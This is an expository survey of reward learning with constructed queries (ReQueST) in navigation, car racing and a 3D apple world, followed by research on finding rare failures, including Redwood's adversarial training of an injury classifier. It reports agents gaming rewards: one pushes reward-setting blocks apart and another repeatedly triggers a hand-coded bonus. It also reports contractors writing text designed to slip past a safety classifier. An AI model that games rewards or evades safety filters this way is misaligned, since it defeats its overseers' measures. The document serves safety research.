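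Reddy and colleagues also varied the realism weight, λ, and found that the best value differed between tasks. Their standard settings were λ = 0 in navigation and λ = ∞ in Car Racing. In navigation, every point in the square is a legitimate position, so a realism penalty has little use. In Car Racing, most of what an unconstrained optimiser can produce could not occur in any drive, and labels on it may teach the reward model little about real drives.

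These values are only a rough guide when people answer the queries, because people may not understand an unrealistic query that a program can easily label. The best λ for human labellers is therefore probably higher than in these experiments, and the designer would have to find it by testing with people.

Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022) later used ReQueST as a baseline in *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*, which studies tasks where an agent arranges objects. They showed the agent one demonstration and let it ask whether other arrangements were acceptable. They gave ReQueST the true simulator and restricted it to one-step queries. Their own method, GEM, represents the goal as a graph of relationships between objects. To find out whether the distance between a square and a circle matters, for example, it removes that relationship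 from the graph, moves the square away and asks whether the result is still acceptable.

GEM also gets more training data from each answer. If a relationship does not depend on direction, GEM can rotate the pair of objects and keep the same label. It needed fewer queries than the baselines, and its rewards worked better in new environments. Netanyahu and colleagues argue that methods that learn only from the states shown in their queries need many queries when the state space is large. In such spaces, improving the representation of what the person might want can reduce the number of labels needed more than improving the search for questions.

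### No advantage without a distribution shift

When the training and test environments were the same, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes did worse. The recorded behaviour then comes from the environment where the agent will later act, so the baselines can get feedback on the right situations without synthesizing any.

ReQueST can then do worse because it uses labels on situations the agent will never encounter. If the agent in the navigation task starts at (0, 0) in the test as well, it can reach the goal without going near the trap, so a precise outline of the trap does not improve its performance. The same labels were decisive when the agent started at (1, 1). ReQueST does not use information about the test environment, so its queries cover the trap in either case.

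This agrees with the older theory of membership queries, in which constructed questions gave little advantage when future examples came from the same source as the recorded ones. It also limits what one can infer from the factor of two, because Reddy and colleagues chose tasks with a severe shift. The shift in the digit task is the most extreme possible, since no digit appears in both environments. With a mild shift, ReQueST's gain would lie somewhere between the two results. A designer who expects little change between training and use has a good reason to label recorded behaviour, unless the rare cases are dangerous enough to justify the extra questions.

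### How much the generator already knew

The digit task is also the most open to the objection that the generator's training data already covered the rare cases. That data included all ten digits, whereas the baselines' queries were limited to 5 to 9, so they had no way to learn what a 0 or a 3 looked like.

Anyone who has unlabelled images of all ten digits can also have some of them labelled. Among 20 images drawn at random from an even mixture, about 10 would show a digit from 0 to 4. Pool-based selection from the generator's own training data would therefore have been a harder baseline to beat than either of the two used. The comparison with random samples from the generator comes closest to this, since those samples also include the missing digits, and it is the better evidence that optimising the questions helps.

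The set-up is still realistic in one respect, because designers often have unlabelled data that covers more situations than the environment where they can safely run an agent. The digit task shows that ReQueST can use such data to learn what the labeller wants, but not that it can discover a kind of situation missing from its generator's training data.

In the navigation task, the researchers wrote the dynamics into the program instead of learning them from data, so the system could predict where each action would take the agent anywhere in the square. It learned that the trap was unsafe without any agent entering it, so the claim that ReQueST can learn about unsafe states without visiting them is literally true for this task. But it only had to learn that the labeller disapproved of the region, because it could already predict how the agent would move there. A robot that has never been near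 a ditch, by contrast, may not be able to predict how it would slide and tip over.

When a system has to learn the dynamics, random exploration may enter unsafe states before the labeller sees the first question. Reddy and colleagues reply that this harm is spread over many tasks. If exploration causes 1,000 unsafe events and the resulting model serves 100 tasks, that is 10 events per task, whereas a method that explores anew for each task causes the full 1,000 every time. This argument requires the tasks to share the same physics, so a new vehicle or an icy road needs fresh data.

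Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest collecting controlled failures, such as a vehicle that stops gently against foam barriers or a robot that drops plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. For a catastrophe such as driving off a cliff, they would treat the area near the edge as the unsafe state, so that it can be recorded without a fall. This keeps the harm small, but it relies on the model generalizing from foam and plastic to the real hazard. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), a follow-up to ReQueST with real people, likewise lists enough safe exploratory trajectories among the method's assumptions.

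### Labels from a program

The simulated labellers answered from the same true reward function that the researchers used to score the agents, so an agent could do well by learning that function, whether or not it matched anyone's wishes. This is a fair way to test the learning algorithm, but it leaves out the problem that reward learning is meant to solve, which is that nobody can write down the reward function.

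Kazantzidis and colleagues raise a more technical problem with clips from a learned simulator. The real game computes its reward from its state, such as which patches of road the car has touched. Clips from the learned simulator come from a different space, and the game's reward function does not correspond to it. They conclude that simulated feedback is not possible in their version of the task, and they used real people. A program that labels such clips has to estimate what they show, and its estimate may differ from a person's judgement where the simulator blurs the edge between road and grass.

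Researchers often leave this gap untested. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) cite a review that two of them wrote of preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024. It found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been validated with people other than their authors. In their own study, eight people rated clips of simulated robots, and they often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same true reward, which a program would not do. They also chose rating scales that ranged from 4 to 12 levels. Still, the agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones.

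The effect of replacing a scripted labeller with people varies a great deal, even within one method. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two on simulated robots. On one walking task, the agent's score fell from 108.1 with a scripted labeller to 90.8 with people. On a hopping task, the score rose slightly, from 105.7 to 109.3, and the results for opening doors and drawers hardly changed.

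People can also disagree with the true reward function for good reasons. The user study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed five volunteers the total true reward of each clip as a reference for close decisions. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. Seeing the totals may have made their other answers more like those a program would have given, so the study could understate how much human and program answers differ.

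All these studies used recorded or sampled behaviour. ReQueST's uncertainty queries are likely to be harder for people to label, since they concentrate on cases near a boundary, where Lang and Baum's labellers were least consistent. Each round of Car Racing queries also needs 200 labels, so at one second per label, 50 rounds would take a person nearly three hours, not counting the time the system spends constructing the queries. Kazantzidis and colleagues consider that repeated construction computationally intensive and hard to scale, partly because the labeller has to remain available throughout.

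A simulated labeller also can't show how people would decide when to stop. The experiments measured performance after different numbers of queries, using a true reward function that a real labeller would not have. Only an experiment with people can show whether someone watching the constructed clips would notice that the model still overrated the far corner of the square, or would approve the model a few queries too early.

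## A 3D world with real labellers

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues replaced the labelling program with people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Paid contractors supplied the recordings that trained ReQueST's simulator and the judgements that trained its reward model. The world was also harder to simulate than a 2D race track because the agent saw it in 3D from a first-person view.

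### Apples, a cliff and two red blocks

The agent's task is to eat apples by walking up to them. Two apples lie in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. An episode ends when the agent eats the third apple or after 900 steps, which is about 15 seconds. The agent receives a colour image 96 pixels wide and 72 high, and can turn and move forwards or backwards. Its starting point, the positions of the two open apples and the colours of the walls and floor vary between episodes.

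This world has two versions, each with its own danger. In the first, the arena has no outer walls, and an agent that walks over the edge falls, which ends the episode. In the second, the distance between two red blocks determines the reward, which is 0 at one metre and rises by 1 with each extra metre. An agent can therefore raise its reward by pushing the blocks apart, without eating anything. The environment moves one of the blocks to signal rewards, and if the agent pushes that one, the environment corrects its position at the next step. If the agent pushes the other block, the false reward lasts until the end of the episode. Touching either block counts as unsafe. The blocks represent any part of an agent's own machinery that it could tamper with.

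Each version came in three arena sizes. The apples stayed in the same area, so a larger arena left more room between them and the danger.

### What the simulator cost in human time

Twenty contractors each spent eight hours steering through the arenas with a keyboard, or 160 person-hours. They were told to explore everywhere, including the edges, to look at things from many distances and angles, and to eat apples only some of the time. Above all, they had to avoid falling off or touching a block. They produced 15,000 recordings with about 10 million frames. At 60 frames per second, this is about 46 hours of play, so less than a third of the paid time became training data.

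The work was monotonous, and some contractors stood idle or walked in a straight line for whole recordings. The researchers counted how often the actions changed in each recording to check that there were not too many idle or straight-line recordings. In one round of feedback, the contractors reported mild motion sickness because the interface lagged.

Each of the six arenas needed its own dynamics model, which had 50 million parameters and was trained on these recordings. Each model took about two weeks to train on eight graphics processors. Training compared the model's predictions with real frames up to 150 steps ahead, which helped it stay coherent over long sequences.

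Judging the clips took only 10 person-hours, so 94% of the human time went into the simulator. Several tasks in one arena could share the simulator, just as Reddy and colleagues spread the harm from exploration over many tasks. Six tasks would take 220 person-hours in total, or about 37 each. A designer with a smaller budget could also accept a less accurate simulator. In a separate test with up to 100,000 recordings of random actions, the prediction error rose gradually as the researchers reduced the data.

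### Drawing a reward curve

The labellers gave their judgements as reward sketches, curves they drew with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at each moment of a clip. Moving the mouse across the drawing area plays the clip forwards or backwards, and the height of the curve at each point becomes the reward for that frame. Cabi and colleagues had used the technique for robots in 2020.

Each clip had 50 frames, less than a second of play. Labellers drew values on a scale from −10 to 10, which the system converted to −1 to 1. They drew 0 if no apple was in view, 2.5 for a distant apple, 5 for a close one and 10 only when the agent was about to reach it. They had to draw −10 as soon as the agent came too close to the edge or a block. The instructions ruled out any value between 0 and −10, so standing too close to the edge got the same score as falling.

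A sketch contains far more information than a comparison, although its 50 values are not 50 independent answers because neighbouring frames are so similar. It also takes longer, about 90 seconds according to Rahtz and colleagues, but the 10 hours they list for 700 sketches imply an average of 51 seconds. To find mistakes, they trained a small reward model on the sketches, corrected the sketches it fitted worst, and repeated this until they found no more problems.

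They also tried the three labels of the original ReQueST, with "good" reserved for the moment of eating an apple. The resulting agent ate barely one apple per episode. Only about 10 of the 500 clips in the first round showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had few examples of success to learn from. A sketch, by contrast, gives the model something to learn whenever an apple is in view. The labels may also have hampered the search for better clips. If the predicted reward is flat except at the moment of eating, a small change to the actions doesn't change it, and the optimiser has no direction to follow. The researchers suspected this but could not test it, because the reward models trained on these labels were too poor.

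### From the reward back to the actions

The 500 clips in the first round showed random actions in the learned simulator. After training a reward model on the sketches of these clips, the system constructed 200 more, half with the highest predicted reward it could find and half with the lowest. It did not use ReQueST's other two kinds of query, which are designed to find disagreement and novelty.

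As in Car Racing, each clip starts from a real image and the optimiser changes only the actions. The image comes from a human recording that the dynamics model did not train on. The system then repeats four steps:

1. The dynamics model predicts the frames that the current actions would lead to.
2. The reward model scores each frame, and the system adds up the scores.
3. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each action would change the total.
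4. The optimiser adjusts the actions accordingly and leaves both networks as they are.

For a total J = R(o₁) + … + R(o_T) over predicted frames o₁ to o_T, the effect of action a_k is

∂J/∂a_k = Σ over t ≥ k of (∂R/∂o_t) × (∂o_t/∂a_k).

The first factor comes from the reward model and gives the effect of each pixel on the score. The second comes from the dynamics model and gives the effect of the action on each pixel. Multiplying them gives the effect of the action on the score, even though the reward model takes no actions as input.

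Suppose the agent walks straight towards an apple and the predicted reward rises by 0.1 per metre. If its two steps have lengths a₁ and a₂, its positions are a₁ and a₁ + a₂, and the total is 0.1a₁ + 0.1(a₁ + a₂) = 0.2a₁ + 0.1a₂. The first step has twice the effect of the second because it changes the agent's position in both frames, so the optimiser lengthens it twice as much. To build a clip with low reward, the optimiser changes the steps in the opposite direction, so the agent backs away from the apple.

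It is unclear how much the 200 optimised clips helped. The agent's performance levelled off after about 250 sketches, but that test mixed random and optimised clips. Labelling the contractors' recordings would have been an even more direct comparison, since the recordings included many close views of the edge. Rahtz and colleagues argue that this would probably need more labels, because it would provide rewards only for states in the recordings, but they did not test it as a baseline. Their experiment therefore shows that people can train an agent with constructed clips, but not how much better those clips are than recorded ones.

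### Fewer falls, but also fewer apples

For comparison, the researchers trained a standard agent with R2D2, an algorithm that learns by trial and error without a simulator of its own. The agent received the exact reward of 1 for each apple and −1 for each fall. In the cliff arenas it learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before learning to stay on the platform. Larger penalties of −5 and −10 per fall prevented it from learning the task.

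The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average and had between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events. An agent that moved at random ate one apple and fell in about half of its episodes, so the task was not trivially safe. All the unsafe events in ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while recording the exploration, and the researchers had not tried very hard to prevent them. They expect more careful contractors would bring the number close to zero. Using recordings of people doing work they would do anyway would add no accidents.

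In the blocks arenas, the standard agent pushed the blocks as far apart as it could. Its reward then stayed high whatever it did, so eating an apple no longer affected it. Only ReQueST learned the task there. The comparison favours ReQueST by design, because the standard agent's reward depended on the blocks' positions, while ReQueST learned its reward from human sketches. But this is also an advantage of a learned reward model, since moving the blocks could not corrupt it. The ReQueST agent still touched blocks more often than it fell off the cliff, because they stood in the way of the apples and were hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

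The results come from 1,500 test episodes per arena, with three reward models trained on the same sketches. One contractor drew the sketches in each round, so the experiment hardly tests how much the outcome depends on the labeller.

### Learning about the edge without a fall

The dynamics model's training data included some falls because of the contractors' slips. To test whether these falls were necessary, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained an unsafe state and repeated the whole procedure, training a new dynamics model, generating new clips, collecting new sketches and training new reward models. The agent was about as safe as before in both the cliff and the blocks arenas.

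This worked because the labellers penalised states near the danger. Suppose they draw a reward of −10 whenever the edge is less than a metre away. Every path over the edge crosses that last metre, so the predicted reward drops before the fall, which steers the planner towards paths that turn back. The simulator only has to show the approach to the edge accurately, and safe recordings contain many examples of this.

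The simulator's predictions beyond the edge can still matter. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) trained a world model, another name for a learned simulator, on recordings in which a robot never entered the failure region. When the model simulated the robot entering that region, the simulated robot teleported to a safe state. A similar error in the apple world could give a walk over the cliff a high predicted reward. For example, ten frames near the edge at −1 each, followed by 90 simulated frames beside an apple at 0.5 each, would give a total reward of 35. The run without unsafe recordings suggests that such errors were uncommon in the apple world, but a designer could not assume this in a new environment.

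### Images that shimmered and dissolved

The simulator's predictions were often unclear. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and in long sequences the scene sometimes became a jumble of colours. If the red blocks were not in view at the start, the dynamics model put them in arbitrary places, so the researchers started the agent where it could see them. More data would help only up to a point, because even a model trained on 100,000 recordings showed some of these faults.

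The instructions told labellers to draw 0 when a clip was too blurred to follow, and to treat a half-visible apple as absent if they were unsure. But 0 was also the value for a clear view of an empty wall, so the labels given to the reward model did not distinguish unclear clips from clips that clearly showed nothing of interest. The "I don't know" answers used by Angluin and colleagues had preserved this distinction.

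Scoring blurred frames 0 can make a blurred plan look safer than a clear one. If the planner compares a path with ten frames near the edge, worth −10 in total, with a path that blurs into colours and scores 0, it chooses the second, even if that path leads over the edge. Discarding blurred clips, however, would leave the reward model with no labels on such frames. It might then rate some of them highly by chance, and the search for high-reward clips would come to favour them. A score of 0 discourages this. A separate "cannot tell" label could have done so too, and would have let the designer choose how cautiously the agent treats what the simulator cannot show.

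Labels cannot recover some missing details. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines simulators that compress a safe and an unsafe state into the same internal code. A safety filter that receives only this code cannot distinguish the two states. If 95 safe transitions and 5 unsafe ones share a code, the filter must block all 100 to stop the 5. A labeller who watches a clip generated from that code cannot distinguish the states either, because both would produce the same picture.

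The blur also affected the reward model. Its predictions fluctuated as apples flickered, and sometimes failed to rise steadily as the agent approached one. In rare cases, the model did not respond to an apple in plain view. In one episode, the agent turned away from an apple and walked off. It had considered a plan that led to the apple, but the reward model had predicted no reward for it.

### A bonus that the agent exploited

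Under the sketching rules, the best behaviour would be to walk up to an apple and stand there, because eating the apple makes it disappear and the reward drops to 0. The reward model could not recognise eating because it saw only one frame at a time and had no memory of earlier ones. The researchers therefore added a rule by hand that gave the agent a bonus of 100 if the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps.

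The agent found another way to trigger the bonus. It walked up to an apple and turned sharply away, so that the apple left its field of view and the predicted reward dropped. Then it turned back and repeated this.

The constructed clips could not have exposed this trick, because the optimiser maximised the predicted reward without the bonus. The bonus was left out because a rule that jumps from 0 to 100 has no useful gradient. Labellers could not have fixed the handwritten rule even if they had seen the agent turn away, because the correct sketch was 0 as soon as the apple was out of sight, and that triggered the bonus. A designer who wants queries to reveal reward hacking has to optimise them for everything the agent will be rewarded for. Here that would have required a search without gradients, which the agent's planner already used. The planner sampled 128 random action sequences of 100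 steps, added the bonus where it applied, followed the best sequence for 50 steps and planned again.

The large bonus also weakened the penalty for danger. The planner discounts rewards by 1% per step into the future, so a plan that spent all 100 steps next to a block would lose only about 63 points. If the planner discounts the bonus in the same way, an apple eaten within the first 40 steps adds more than 67. A plan that passed close to a block on the way to an apple could therefore outscore one that avoided both. The agent would avoid the block only if the 128 sequences included a safer route to the apple.

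### Deciding when the agent is ready

Rahtz and colleagues used two rounds of sketches, so their experiment did not test whether a labeller would stop at the right time. In principle, someone could watch the finished agent complete whole episodes in the learned simulator and approve or reject it. But the simulator would have to stay coherent for 900 steps and closely match the real environment, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs did neither.

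They looked for other ways to compare reward models. The error on held-out sketches predicted the agent's performance poorly, partly because the clips did not show the same mix of states that the agent would visit. The researchers got the clearest impression by walking through the simulator themselves while watching a graph of the predicted reward, but this was too slow for comparing many models. In the end, they chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the environment.

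Such trial runs are impossible where a fall does real damage, as the paper points out. The unsafe events reported for ReQueST's training are all contractors' slips, so they don't include any falls in these trial runs. The standard agent needed tuning runs too, which makes the comparison between the two less unfair than it might seem. But the claim that ReQueST can train an agent with almost no accidents depends on choosing the settings without accidents, and nobody has yet shown how to do that.

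### Dropped cups, helicopters and hidden tampering

Labelling the approach to a danger works only if the danger develops gradually. If a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, the cup is safe until the grip opens, and then it is lost almost immediately. Rahtz and colleagues suggest that the agent might still be safe if it keeps to behaviour with a high predicted reward, such as carrying the cup with the gripper closed. They add that this fails when the danger lies on the way to the goal, as the blocks did.

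The method also needs many people who can explore without accidents. Anyone can steer through an arena of apples, so 20 contractors could share the work. If only three pilots could fly a helicopter safely in the required conditions, each would have to fly for more than 50 hours to reach the same 160-hour total. Aerobatics would be even harder, because ordinary flight doesn't show how the aircraft behaves in a loop, and the pilots would have to demonstrate the manoeuvres themselves.

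Finally, labellers have to be able to recognise an unsafe state. The blocks were bright red, and the instructions told labellers to penalise any approach to them. A more capable system might tamper with its reward in a way that looks harmless, and labellers would then give a good score to a clip they should have penalised. Constructing more clips would not help, because the error is in the labels. The researchers expect this problem to require scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge behaviour they could not evaluate alone.

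### Later experiments with people and robots

The published successors have mostly stayed in simulation, and some returned to simulated labellers. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) replaced ReQueST's labels with comparisons, which are less work than labelling every state. Its planner improves its actions over several rounds, and the system pairs imagined trajectories from different rounds so that the labeller isn't comparing near copies. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to scratch an itch on a person's arm without pressing too hard. After 80 comparisons, the method scored −26.9, against −46.1 for PEBBLE, which learns from comparisons without a simulator. The method used 8 training runs, and PEBBLE used 100.

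That count leaves out the 2,500 trajectories that trained the dynamics model, while PEBBLE used only 150 in its preparatory phase. The reduction in real interaction appears only when many users share one dynamics model. The agent also acts in the environment while it is still learning the reward, which ReQueST avoids. The labeller was a program that never made mistakes, and Liu and colleagues left a study with people to future work.

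In *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues reran ReQueST in Car Racing with human labels and measured how long the labeller had to wait. Each 50-step clip took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to construct. ReQueST needed 45 clips to reach its highest return, so the labeller waited 145 minutes, more than twice as long as the labelling took.

Their alternative removes the optimiser. A person drives in the learned simulator for about five minutes, deliberately visiting the grass as well as the road, and the queries come from these drives. With the same kind of labels, this gave a higher return than ReQueST for every number of labels tested, and the clips were more varied. Nobody has to wait for the optimiser, and a person who knows the task can reach dangerous situations directly. However, the drives take place before there is a reward model,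 so they cannot target its later mistakes. This matters little in Car Racing, where the grass is the obvious danger, but in the navigation task the search for high predicted reward found the false reward in the far corner.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also asked labellers for the reason behind each choice. If a labeller prefers clip A because clip B is unsafe, the reward model's target probability for A being preferred is 1. If both clips are safe and A makes more progress, the target is 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model meets a target of 0.75 when A's total predicted reward is higher by ln(0.75 / 0.25), about 1.1. No finite gap meets a target of 1, so training keeps widening the gap between safe and unsafe clips. Asking for reasons added less than a second per query. It lowered the car's average return from 2,423 to 2,097 but kept the car on the road, whereas without it the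 car spent 6.3% of its steps on the grass or kerb.

Labellers could skip a clip if the simulator had garbled it, so "cannot tell" was not recorded as neutral. A second person labelled the same queries, and most disagreements concerned garbled or ambiguous clips. Among the queries that both people answered, they disagreed on 2% of those with an unsafe clip and 23% of the rest. The low disagreement on unsafe clips matters because the method failed when more than about 10% of the answers about them were wrong, although it tolerated many wrong answers about safe driving.

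The simulator also needed much less training data than the one for the apple world. It was trained on 600 recorded drives. With only 25, the car still mostly stayed on the road, but with 10 planning no longer worked. The recordings included some deliberately unsafe driving, which Kazantzidis and colleagues consider necessary for a good simulator. The apple experiment without unsafe recordings suggests that it can be enough to record the approach to a danger, at least when the danger is as visible as a cliff edge.

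Robot safety researchers have since adopted part of the idea. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a world model to predict which situations will inevitably end in failure, for example when a robot handles a bag of sweets. But its labels mark failures in recorded observations, so the failures have to occur before anyone can label them. Unlike this method, constructed clips judged by people have not yet been tested on a physical robot. Kazantzidis and colleagues had named a laboratory robot that navigates a room as a possible next step, but the extended version of their study in July 2026 again used simulated car racing.

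## Searching for rare failures: injuries in generated stories

ReQueST searches for mistakes in a reward model before an agent acts on it. A finished agent can still fail in a few situations out of many thousands, which its designer also has to find. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) developed a way to search for these failures and tested it in simulators, where a program detects every failure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later worked on the same problem for text, where only people could judge whether a failure had occurred.

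### Learning from agents that fail more often

Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. One drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated humanoid that started in a random standing pose, and failed if the humanoid fell over. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who picked poses at random would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the agent's whole training had taken.

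A neural network could learn to predict which poses are dangerous, but it would need many examples of falls, and the finished agent almost never falls. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a network on records from the agent's training, when its earlier, weaker versions fell far more often. The network predicts the chance of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. Its predictions are often too high for the finished agent, but this does little harm because the search only uses them to rank starting conditions by danger.

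To find a fall, the system draws 10,000 poses at random, runs the agent from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with new poses until the agent falls. For the median agent, this cut the expected number of episodes from 110,000 to 33. Finding a fall took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, not counting the 70 minutes needed to train the network. For the car, the expected number of episodes dropped from 1,000 to 5.

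The method is a form of pool-based selection in which a program can add as many candidates to the pool as needed. The candidates come from the same source as the ordinary starting conditions, so any failure the method finds could also happen in normal operation. Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This took about 10,000 episodes for the median humanoid agent. For one agent, none of the old failures recurred, although the agent still fell from other poses.

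### Correcting the failure rate

A tester who deliberately picks dangerous starting conditions sees far more failures than users will. Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each failure in proportion to how common its starting condition is in ordinary use:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ c(x) × p(x) / q(x).

Here n is the number of tests, and c(x) is 1 if the agent failed from starting condition x and 0 if it didn't. The probability of x is p(x) in ordinary use and q(x) in the tests.

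Suppose 1% of tracks have a hairpin bend, and the car crashes on 10% of those tracks and on no others. Its true failure rate is therefore 0.001, or an average of one crash in 1,000 random tests. If the tester uses hairpin tracks for half of the 1,000 tests, the car crashes about 50 times. Each crash has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.001. This matches the true rate and is based on about 50 crashes instead of one.

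The estimate becomes unreliable if the network fails to detect a danger. Suppose the car also crashes on 1 in 1,000 of the ordinary tracks, which raises the true rate to about 0.002. The 500 tests on ordinary tracks will include no such crash 61% of the time, and the estimate will then be about 0.001, half the true rate. If one such crash occurs, its weight is 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, and the estimate jumps to about 0.003. The average over many repetitions is correct, but a single estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

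Uesato and colleagues proved that the estimated failure rate varies least when the tester samples each starting condition in proportion to how common it is multiplied by the square root of its risk. If two conditions are equally common but one has a hundredth of the other's risk, it gets a tenth as many tests. To have a 95% chance of coming within a factor of three of the true rate, the researchers needed 750 tests for the car instead of 11,000, and 15,000 for the humanoid instead of 510,000. They could check this against millions of ordinary episodes they had also run. If a finished agent fails in ways its earlier versions never did, the network has no examples of those failures to learn from, and the search may miss them.

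### A filter for injuries

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a system at Redwood Research that continued stories without injuring any characters. A language model trained on fan fiction read three sentences and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury and rejected the sentence if the probability was above a threshold. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as an injury, including illness and death. Contractors could apply this rule without special training, but no program could do it for them.

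The first classifier learned from 166,210 passages that people had labelled. Ziegler and colleagues then used adversarial training, which means training a model on examples that someone made in order to cause mistakes. They did this in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier also scored as safe.
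3. Contractors rewrote passages with an editing tool that suggested changes of wording.

After each round, people labelled the new passages and the researchers trained a new classifier. They removed some of the original training passages to keep the total the same, so any improvement had to come from the kind of examples rather than their number.

The threshold could be very strict because the system can write another sentence after rejecting one. Ziegler and colleagues rejected every sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%. This discarded a quarter of the harmless sentences, but people who compared filtered and unfiltered continuations still preferred the filtered ones 49% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. They attribute much of the system's reliability to this threshold. Such a strict threshold might not carry over to tasks where wrongly rejecting an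 answer causes serious problems.

### Harder to attack, but no safer on ordinary text

To measure the failure rate on ordinary text, the researchers collected 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The first and last classifiers each missed two of these injuries. The researchers estimated that 3.0 in 100,000 accepted sentences contained an injury before the adversarial training and 2.2 in 100,000 after it, a difference well within the margin of error. Even if the training had halved the miss rate, a test set of this size would on average have shown one miss instead of two. The last classifier's two misses were debatable. In one, a character says that another "didn't look so good" the last time they met, which could mean that he was injured, ill or drunk.

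The classifiers did improve on text written to cause mistakes. The tool accepted only passages whose injuries the target classifier missed, so each classifier had a 100% miss rate on the passages aimed at it. On passages aimed at other classifiers, the miss rate fell from round to round. Contractors also needed about twice as long to find a new failure.

| Average time to find one failure | First classifier | After all three rounds |
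|---|---|---|
| Contractors without the editing tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Contractors with the editing tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Finding a failure by reading would take much longer. At 3.0 failures per 100,000 accepted sentences, a person who spent ten seconds on each sentence would read for about 93 hours before finding one. But a reader would find failures that the system produces, while the contractors could change both the story and its continuation until the text no longer resembled anything the generator would write. In ReQueST's terms, their search had a realism weight close to zero.

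Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), was more critical of the project four months later in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen well short. Adversarial training had neither lowered the failure rate on random text nor removed the glaring failures, and Ziegler thought Redwood's original announcement had been too positive. He suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' rewrites. It would then flag text that looks edited more readily without getting better at recognising injuries elsewhere, which would explain why the attacks took longer while the results on ordinary text stayed the same.

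Ziegler did not think the project proved that the approach fails, because the team could have trained the classifier better. It updated the classifier only once while collecting the final set of rewrites, so contractors could reuse the same tactics many times. If the team had retrained after many small batches, passages with telltale signs would have stopped getting past the classifier, and contractors would have had to write failures that looked like ordinary stories. The classifiers were also small. With the cut-off at 50%, the classifier still labeled more than 99% of a held-out set of rewrites harmless, although people had found injuries in most rewrites of this kind.

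### People, tools and models as writers

The contractors' instructions worked like an acquisition function. They told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do this was to write an injury that barely counted as one. In a typical example, one character's remark only hints that another cut someone's throat the day before. Among passages labelled twice, the two labels differed for 0.4% of the ordinary ones and 10.2% of the adversarial ones. Lang and Baum's optimiser had similarly moved towards the boundary between a 5 and a 7, although the contractors' sentences were all readable. Ziegler suggested rewarding contractors for severe injuries instead.

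The user's skill and aim mattered as much as the tool. With the same tool, one of the researchers took about 40 minutes to produce a passage in which a character plainly dies, but the classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%. The tool's suggestions made contractors roughly one and a half times as fast but did not lead them to failures this clear.

GPT-3 wrote the most examples, turning 1,492 handwritten training passages into 12,514 paraphrases. Labellers found an injury in only 21% of the paraphrases, compared with 46% of the handwritten passages and 62% of the tool-assisted ones. The paraphrases therefore added about 2,600 passages with injuries, but labellers had to read about 9,900 without injuries to find them. Paraphrases also stay close to the original writers' ideas, so they are unlikely to reveal a new kind of failure.

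Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to invent failures by itself, but did not succeed. They rewarded it for writing passages on which two classifiers, trained on somewhat different data, gave very different answers. Often the passage was harmless and one classifier had wrongly rejected it. The model's passages also became repetitive. When the classifiers disagree, one of them is wrong, but a person still has to decide which. The researchers add that a model trained to invent failures cannot be expected to judge passages more accurately than the best classifier, because if it did, they could turn it into a better classifier.

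In a comment on dmz's post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 recognised a similar death scene when it went through the text sentence by sentence. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the researcher had written the passage to make a different model fail, and that the relevant question was how long it would take to find a failure in GPT-3 with the same tools. A constructed failure is therefore evidence about the model it was made for, and testing a stronger model requires a separate search.

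### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

A search for failures does not show how often they will occur among millions of users, and a random sample may contain none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to extrapolate from a random sample. A language model's replies are partly random, so each query has some probability of producing a given behaviour, even if no reply has shown it yet. The method measures these probabilities for the sampled queries and predicts the largest probability among many more queries.

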